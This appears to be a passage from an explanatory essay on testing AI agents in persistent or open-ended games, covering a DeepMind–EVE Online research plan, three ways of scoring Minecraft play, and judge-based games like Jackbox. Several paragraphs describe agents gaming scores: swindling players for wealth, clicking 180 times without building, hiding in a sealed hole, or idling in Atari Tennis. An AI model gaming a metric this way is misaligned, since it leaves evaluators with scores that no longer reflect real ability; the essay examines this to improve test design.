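Tests that last an hour or two can't show whether an agent would remember a promise months later or regret a decision after a year. To test for this, Google DeepMind has turned to EVE Online, a space game that thousands of people have played in a single shared universe since 2003. Players run its economy, form alliances and go to war, and the universe doesn't reset. Moufarek and Bolton say the game requires continual learning, long-term memory, planning over weeks or years, and dealing with many other players with their own plans.

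The partnership with the game's maker, Fenris Creations, has three stages. Research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, away from live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program parts of the world, so the rules can change. Google DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only once their abilities were mature. When the partners described this plan in August 2026, they had reported no results from agents playing the game, but they had delivered a help system that uses Gemini to pass on experienced players' answers to beginners.

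The first stage is safe, but it removes most of what makes EVE interesting as a test. The prices, betrayals and wars come from people, and an offline copy doesn't contain them unless the researchers fill it with agents. The second stage depends on how well EVE's studio, Fenris, does as a company. According to The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026), Fenris is shrinking its team in Reykjavík and has proposed job cuts in London, with most of the cuts falling on the spin-offs EVE Frontier and EVE Vanguard.

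A persistent world also lacks an obvious score. An agent's wealth is easy to count, but the agent could get rich by swindling other players, which EVE largely permits. Researchers couldn't repeat the test either, because the second agent would enter a universe that the first had already changed.

### Minecraft scored three ways

The same difficulty runs through most of these proposals. The more open the goal, the harder it is to produce a score that a second tester would agree with. Minecraft is a good place to see this, because the same play can be scored in several ways. Suppose three players each spend ten hours in identical worlds, which is 30 days on the game's clock. The miner makes a diamond shovel but keeps dying. The builder makes a handsome village house and dies once. The hider digs a hole, seals the top and stands still. Judges compare their efforts at house-building, and the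 scores might look like this:

| Player | Made a diamond shovel | Comparisons won | Days before first death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | Yes | 40% | 2 |
| Builder | No | 95% | 9 |
| Hider | No | 15% | 30 |

Each score has a different winner.

Anyone can check for the diamond shovel, so two testers will always agree about it. The score depends on knowing and carrying out a fixed chain of steps, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. But Milani and colleagues point out that many techniques that "solved" getting a diamond had relied on easier conditions, such as access to the game's internal data or simplified rules. A score can also mislead if it counts only the best of many attempts. In the 2022 contest's introductory task, which was to make a diamond shovel, an agent's score was its best result in 20 attempts. At the time one of OpenAI's models could get a diamond in 20% of its attempts.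 Its chance of getting at least one in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99%, so a best-of-20 score would make an unreliable player look reliable. The organisers chose the rule because the task was only meant to introduce newcomers to the software.

Judges reward what they can see and care about. An agent that controls the camera can show its house from the best side, and one that moves like a person may get credit for it. Shah and colleagues accepted this in a contest, where the goal was to please the judges, but said that real applications would need evidence that the judgments track real value. Simple measures used in place of judges are even easier to exploit. People building a village house clicked the right mouse button about 180 times, so Milani and colleagues suggested watching that number as a rough sign of progress. They warned against training an agent to raise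 it, since the agent could click 180 times without building a house.

A preference score also depends on which other agents take part. If the miner beats the hider in 75% of comparisons and the builder in 5%, it wins 40% overall, as in the table. With eight more hiders in the contest, it would win 68% without playing any better. TrueSkill adjusts for the strength of opponents, but BASALT's final scores were still relative to that year's entrants, so they can't show whether agents improved from one year to the next.

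Counting days survived in Minecraft rewards hiding, even though it is objective and avoids the set tasks and finish line that critics object to. A character that stands still barely gets hungry, and monsters can't reach it in a sealed hole. The program that did nothing in Atari Tennis succeeded in the same way, and GPT-6 Astra's long spell of growing potatoes would have earned an excellent survival score. Long survival isn't taken as a sign of intelligence in animals either. Ocean quahogs, a kind of clam, can live for centuries buried in the seabed.

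A tester could make characters go hungry faster so that hiding no longer works. The score would then reward farming, and the tester might next add raiders to threaten the farms. Each change improves the test but also brings back some of the designer's view of what a good player does, which the survival score was supposed to leave out. So a test can have both an open goal and an exact score, but the score may measure something nobody wanted to know.

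Some games make human judgment part of the rules. Mike Cook, an AI researcher and game designer, suggested to VentureBeat that the Jackbox party games would be a better challenge than Pong because they call for creativity, bluffing and humour. In several of them, players write jokes and vote for the funniest. The votes are easy to count, but they only measure what the people voting found funny.
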